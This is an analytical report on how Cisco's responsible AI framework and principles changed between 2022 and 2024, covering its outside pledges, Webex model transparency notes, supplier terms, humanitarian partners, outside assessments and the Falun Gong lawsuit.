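The most important change is to assessments. The 2024 text covers risks to privacy, security and human rights more generally, so it fits cases such as the security product that wrongly cuts off a hospital's network much better. Cisco also promises assessments that "meet or exceed assessment standards in the markets in which we operate". However, it does not define "relevant", so it keeps some freedom to decide which uses need an assessment.

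The wider definition of an incident is also useful for generative AI. A summariser that invents a decision or reveals confidential text may not discriminate against anyone, but Cisco's incident process now covers the failure. However, the framework still has the Responsible AI Committee review incident reports "for bias or discrimination", so it is unclear whether a serious failure of another kind would reach senior executives.

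Cisco does not explain who belongs to the AI Governance Team or how it differs from the team it replaced. The *FY24 Purpose Report* mentions the AI Governance program together with the AI Impact Assessments. If the same people run both, the framework does not prevent them from investigating a failure in a feature they had assessed.

The omission of bias mitigation and model monitoring weakens the written framework, since these were the parts of the 2022 version closest to NIST's measure function. Monitoring needs its own commitment because a problem can appear months after launch even if the company assessed the model thoroughly beforehand. Cisco may still do this work. In August 2026, its *Responsible AI* web page listed both controls and the three forums missing from the revised framework, and it still directed incident reports to the Responsible AI Committee. Cisco has not explained whether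 the web page or the revised framework takes precedence.

In a smaller change, Cisco replaced the 2022 framework's reference to embedding security, privacy and human rights "processes" in AI design with one to incorporating "principles" in 2024. A team can show that it completed a process more easily than it can show that it incorporated a principle. Cisco's later claim that it "incorporated" such principles into AI design in 2018 follows the 2024 wording rather than the 2022 wording.

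### The revised principles

Cisco kept all six principles but weakened transparency in two places. The better-known change is in the working practice, where Cisco now aims to tell users "as appropriate" when and how a product uses AI. The revision added the "how" and information about data use, but Cisco does not say who decides what is appropriate.

The other change is more serious. In 2022 Cisco promised to inform customers about important AI decisions, but in 2024 it only gave informing users as an example of a practice that builds trust. It also removed the sentence about disagreeing with a decision. Customers can still raise concerns through a feedback channel, which Cisco moved from the fairness principle to the accountability principle. This makes it clearer that complaints need not be about bias.

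Under its fairness principle, Cisco now mentions stereotypes as well as bias, and calls testing across demographic, linguistic and geographic groups "an important step". Such testing suits language models, which may work well in English and badly in a language with less training data. But Cisco mentions the tests in its general statement and does not add them to its working practice. In that practice, it still seeks to find and correct bias only where AI is directly involved in consequential decisions, even though its assessments now extend beyond those decisions.

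The **privacy** text hardly changed. Under **security**, Cisco replaced testing against "conventional as well as adversarial machine-learning attacks" with testing against "cyber-attacks". The new term is broad enough to include both, so the change does not show that Cisco stopped any tests, but customers lost an explicit commitment. Omitting adversarial machine-learning attacks was odd for the period, since an attacker can manipulate a language model with instructions hidden in an ordinary document. Cisco also dropped the statement that it had added security controls specifically for AI.

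The reliability principle improved most clearly. Cisco had promised extra controls for systems that could affect safety. It extended that promise to other potentially higher-risk uses and added further validation and testing. It also now reviews whether a system's controls are "adequate", whereas before it checked only that teams were building them in.

Neither 2024 document contains the words "generative AI", although the references to third-party models and linguistic testing are relevant to it. The reliability principle still calls for "replicable results", but Cisco does not explain how this applies to a summariser or how many mistakes would be too many. Webex customers who want to know whether Cisco offers service-level agreements (guaranteed standards of performance) for AI features get a description of its testing and a link to the principles.

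## Outside pledges, use in practice and outside scrutiny, 2024 to 2026

On 24 April 2024 Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Five months later Cisco joined the EU AI Pact, which the European Commission set up to prepare companies for the EU's AI Act. Both pledges are voluntary, and neither gives outsiders the power to inspect Cisco's AI.

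### The Rome Call and the EU AI Pact

The Vatican's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) reports that Robbins signed the Call after an audience with Pope Francis and linked it to Cisco's belief that technology needs a foundation of trust. Cisco had little to change in its written principles, because they overlap heavily with the six in the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020).

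| Rome Call | Meaning in the 2020 text | Nearest Cisco principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must, in principle, be explainable | Transparency | Cisco concentrates on telling users that AI is in use |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, and everyone can benefit | Fairness, in part | Cisco deals with bias more than with sharing the benefits |
| Responsibility | Designers and deployers act responsibly and openly | Accountability | Close match |
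| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Fairness | Cisco's working practice covers only consequential decisions |
| Reliability | Systems work reliably | Reliability | Cisco adds testing and extra controls for higher-risk uses |
| Security and privacy | Systems work securely and respect users' privacy | Security; privacy | Cisco treats them separately and in more detail |

The Call is firmer on disclosure than Cisco's principles. It proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose of an algorithm that makes decisions, and it states that each person must be aware when he or she is dealing with a machine. Cisco signed the Call at about the time it loosened its own statement on disclosure. Under its revised principles, which were probably in circulation by the same month, Cisco aims only to tell users about AI "as appropriate".

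*The call*, a later summary from the Rome Call, says signatories commit to "follow and comply with" the principles. But the Call does not provide for reporting, inspection or penalties. When it appeared, Fortune (2020) predicted that critics might call it vague, impractical and lacking in enforcement mechanisms.

The AI Pact is more practical. TVBEurope's *Adobe, Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft sign up to EU's AI Pact pledge* reported that Cisco was one of more than 100 companies in the first group of signatories. The Commission marked the signing in Brussels on 25 September 2024. The European Commission's *AI Pact* states that every signatory makes at least three commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to identify systems likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, and to promote AI literacy among staff. Over half of the signatories made further commitments, such as ensuring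 human oversight or labelling AI-generated content. Cisco's post on joining mentions only the three core commitments.

Cisco could point to existing work for each commitment. Its principles and framework serve as its governance strategy, and it uses the AI Impact Assessment to find risky uses. For literacy, it had made training on safe and trustworthy AI use mandatory for employees worldwide. The assessment is the weakest match for its commitment, because "high-risk" is a legal category in the AI Act, whereas Cisco assesses products against its own six principles. An assessment could collect the facts needed to classify a product under the Act, but Cisco does not name any product it expects to be classified as high-risk.

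Cisco also cited a goal of training 25 million people in digital skills, including AI, by 2032. It has since brought the deadline forward to fiscal 2030 and counted 11.9 million learners by the end of fiscal 2025. This result is measurable, but it concerns general digital skills rather than how Cisco builds AI. The pledges are not legally binding, but the Commission invited signatories to report their progress publicly at an event on 15 December 2025.

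### What Cisco discloses about its models

Customers can see most of the framework's practical effect in the AI Transparency Technical Notes for Webex. Cisco promises a note for every model in its generally available collaboration products, and organises them by model because one model often runs several features. Each note describes the model, lists the features it runs and summarises the framework and principles. If another company made the model, the note links to that company's documentation. Cisco treats its own design choices as proprietary.

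Cisco's *Text Summarization AI Transparency Technical Note*, dated 11 March 2024, covers the Webex Connect summariser. Cisco chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for its balance of cost, speed and quality. It warns that the feature is suitable only for conversations and can produce unpredictable results with other kinds of text. It also advises customers to mask or remove sensitive data, such as health information, before submitting a transcript, because Cisco does not filter it out. This advice is probably the most useful part of the note, since a hospital's call centre might easily assume that Cisco does the filtering.

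According to the note, Cisco turned on Microsoft's filter for harmful content but turned off its abuse monitoring, which would have logged data for people to check. Cisco's own authorised reviewers "may sample the inputs to and outputs from these models periodically". However, Cisco states on a Webex help page that it does not retain customers' input after the model has processed it. The reviewers may work only with test data, or the two statements may apply to different products.

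The note is much weaker on fairness and performance. For training data, Cisco refers readers to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-3, an earlier model than the one in the feature. Its fairness entry only refers readers to Microsoft's documentation. The note includes no error rates and no findings from the AI Impact Assessment that Cisco states the feature went through. It also does not list which demographic groups the data represents, although the 2022 principles had set a goal of telling users this.

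In the safety section, Cisco also warns about harmful content in "the description of the code requested by developers", which has nothing to do with summarising calls. Cisco probably copied this passage from a note on a coding tool, which suggests that nobody checked the section closely against the feature. To its credit, Cisco published the note while the feature was still an optional beta and its own rule did not yet require one.

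Cisco has since published a note for the Webex AI Agent and lists it in *Understanding AI Agents and Services in Webex Contact Center*. This kind of agent talks to customers itself instead of summarising what human staff said. Slides in Cisco's *Exploring Webex Contact Center and the AI Around It* (2025) show guardrails on the input and output of the agent's language model. These are product controls, and Cisco does not present them as a change to the framework.

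On the help page, Cisco also writes that "every AI powered feature at Cisco" undergoes an AI Impact Assessment. This commitment is firmer than the one in the revised framework, which requires assessments only for "relevant" uses. Customers cannot check the claim because Cisco does not publish a list of the features it has assessed.

### Terms for suppliers and subcontractors

Cisco has written the framework into at least one contract. Its *Subcontractor Generative Artificial Intelligence Exhibit* (2025), last modified on 31 July, applies to firms that perform professional services on Cisco's behalf. A subcontractor that wants to use generative AI must maintain a responsible AI framework that "meets the standard" of Cisco's framework and principles. It must assess each tool for security, privacy and responsible AI before using it and regularly afterwards. A person must review all AI-assisted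 work before it reaches Cisco or a customer, and the subcontractor remains liable for errors.

Cisco can audit compliance with 14 days' notice, or without notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It would start with documents and interviews, and examine the tool itself only as a last resort. Cisco has published no comparable arrangement for customers to audit Cisco's own AI.

The terms on data are the most precise. Neither the tool's provider nor the company behind its language model may train on Cisco's data, and the language model company may not store it. A subcontractor would find it harder to tell whether its framework met Cisco's standard, because Cisco's principles are general commitments with qualifications such as "as appropriate". An auditor could easily check whether a person had reviewed a document, but not as easily whether a subcontractor had been transparent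 enough.

Cisco's *Supplier Artificial Intelligence Policy* (April 2025) covers suppliers more generally and does not mention the six principles. Suppliers that use AI in their work for Cisco must have a governance programme that meets or exceeds "current best industry standards". They may not train AI on Cisco's protected data without written permission, which normally lasts one year. Cisco may audit the governance programme of any supplier that asks for this permission. The policy therefore protects Cisco's data well but does less for people whom a supplier's AI might treat unfairly.

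### Humanitarian partners

In August 2026 Cisco extended the principles to its choice of charitable partners. Cisco wrote in *How Responsible AI Is Changing the Way Organizations Assess Humanitarian Needs* (2026) that it looks for partners "who hold themselves to the same standards we do". Its example was Kobo, whose free survey software, KoboToolbox, helps relief organisations find out what people need after a disaster. Kobo tests models on synthetic data before it writes any code, and runs open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on its own systems so no outside company receives the survey data. Users must review AI-generated transcripts and translations before anyone acts on them. UN Women tried these features in 14 countries, with data from more than 14,000 people.

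Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026), published in November, describes a second example. That July, the International Rescue Committee (IRC) had begun a pilot in Mexico of SignpostChat, which answers questions from people who need shelter, food or other help. The IRC first ran simulations and had testers try to make the system fail. The AI agent labels each message by topic and risk. It answers some messages on its own, answers others but flags them for later review, and passes the most sensitive straight to a caseworker. Most people now get a first reply in under 10 seconds, while before they sometimes waited days.

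These safeguards sound sensible, and Cisco describes them in more detail than it usually does the safeguards in its own products. But the posts are weak evidence that the principles determine whom Cisco supports. Cisco has worked with Kobo since 2014, and its foundation funded the forerunner of Signpost in 2015, so both relationships predate the principles by at least seven years. The principles may have influenced the decision to fund the newer AI features, but Cisco does not describe assessing either partner against the six principles or turning anyone down. It also gives no error rates for either system, although a wrong address for a shelter could put someone in danger.

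### Later versions and published figures

In November 2026, Cisco still described its approach in terms of six principles. The subcontractor terms of July 2025 and the Kobo post of August 2026 both link to the framework and principles on Cisco's site, but the links do not show whether the wording has changed since 2024.

In September 2026, Cisco's responsible AI web page still partly followed the 2022 framework, although the company had added a section on the transparency notes. The page listed posts from August 2022 and November 2023 as further reading on governance.

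Cisco also has a security and safety framework for companies that use AI, which CX Today covered in *Cisco Reveals Security and Safety Framework for Enterprise AI Readiness*. The framework gives a customer's teams a common way to discuss AI risks. Despite the similar name, it is not a new version of the Responsible AI Framework.

Cisco's annual Purpose Reports contain few figures on AI governance. The *FY23 Purpose Report* explains that Responsible AI impact assessments consider vulnerable users and unintended uses, but its overview of the assessments gives no total. The fiscal 2024 total of more than 275 assessments is still the main published figure. Cisco's highlights and goals pages for fiscal 2025 give figures for volunteer hours, recycled plastic and packaging foam, but not for AI assessments, refused proposals or AI incidents.

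*Prioritizing Security, Privacy, and Trust in the AI Era* (2026), an excerpt from Cisco's fiscal 2025 report, says that the company's Talos researchers found and disclosed more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities that fiscal year, but it gives no such figure for biased or unreliable AI. Cisco also began sending product developers questionnaires about how they collect, use and store data, and it turns the answers into public "Offer Disclosures". Customers can learn more about data from these disclosures, but not how often a model is wrong.

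### Outside assessments

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) included Cisco in an index of US companies' human rights commitments, with findings as of July 2025. The entry on responsible AI quotes the opening of Cisco's principles. The index tracks commitments, so the entry confirms that Cisco has published principles but not that it follows them. The Centre also quotes, without testing it, Cisco's doubtful claim that it built human rights principles into AI design in 2018.

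The index reproduces the human rights issues that Cisco ranked as most salient in fiscal 2025, including privacy, labour rights, freedom of expression and access to remedy. Discrimination is not on the list, although Cisco added it to its main issues in 2020 and the fairness principle depends on addressing it. Cisco's human rights policy still commits the company to respecting the rights of vulnerable groups, so the omission may reflect a new ranking rather than a withdrawn commitment.

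Cisco does not belong to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups and others that works on privacy and free expression. It signed a 2024 business statement supporting the EU's directive on corporate due diligence, which legally requires large companies to check for human rights harm. Cisco also reported in fiscal 2023 that it had risen from 11th to third of 60 technology companies in a KnowTheChain benchmark, which covers human rights risks in supply chains and does not assess Cisco's AI.

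### The China lawsuit and Cisco's replies

The best-documented criticism of Cisco concerns its sales to the Chinese authorities. Wolfe reported for Reuters that the Supreme Court ended the Falun Gong case in June 2026. The justices held, six to three, that courts cannot create new rights to sue over violations of international law, so the plaintiffs could not use the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, against Cisco. The court also voted eight to one to reject claims against two Cisco executives under a 1991 law on torture.

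In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (2026), the Supreme Court of the United States reversed the Ninth Circuit appeals court and returned the case to it for proceedings consistent with the ruling. The appeals court has little discretion, since Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the claims under the 1789 law "must be dismissed". Paul Hoffman, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said it was now up to Congress to act.

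No court weighed the evidence in this case at trial. A judge dismissed it in 2014 because its links to the United States were too weak. The Ninth Circuit revived it in 2023 after finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged "essential technical assistance" by Cisco. That ruling let the case continue but did not establish that the allegations were true. A separate suit by three jailed Chinese writers also failed in 2014. The judge in that suit found that Cisco was not at fault for abuses committed with the censorship network, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco Systems lawsuits (re China)*.

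Cisco calls the Falun Gong allegations unfounded and offensive, and maintains that it sells the same equipment in China as elsewhere. That answer is incomplete, because a company can promote standard equipment for a repressive purpose. The Associated Press has reviewed company presentations, and in one from 2008, Sherman reports, Cisco advertised that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

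The alleged conduct took place more than a decade before Cisco published its AI principles, so it is not evidence of how well the framework works. But it does show why it matters that the framework does not address whether to sell to a particular customer. Cisco handles that question in its human rights programme. According to the fiscal 2023 report, it examines transactions with a heightened human rights risk, considering the product's capabilities, purpose and users.

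Cisco (2025) repeated this in an April 2025 response about human rights and concerns raised by employees. It added that it sells through local partners, who must comply with trade laws. Indirect sales can make it harder for a manufacturer to know who will use a product and how, so the checks depend partly on what the partners tell Cisco. Cisco did not mention AI in the response or say how many sales it had refused.
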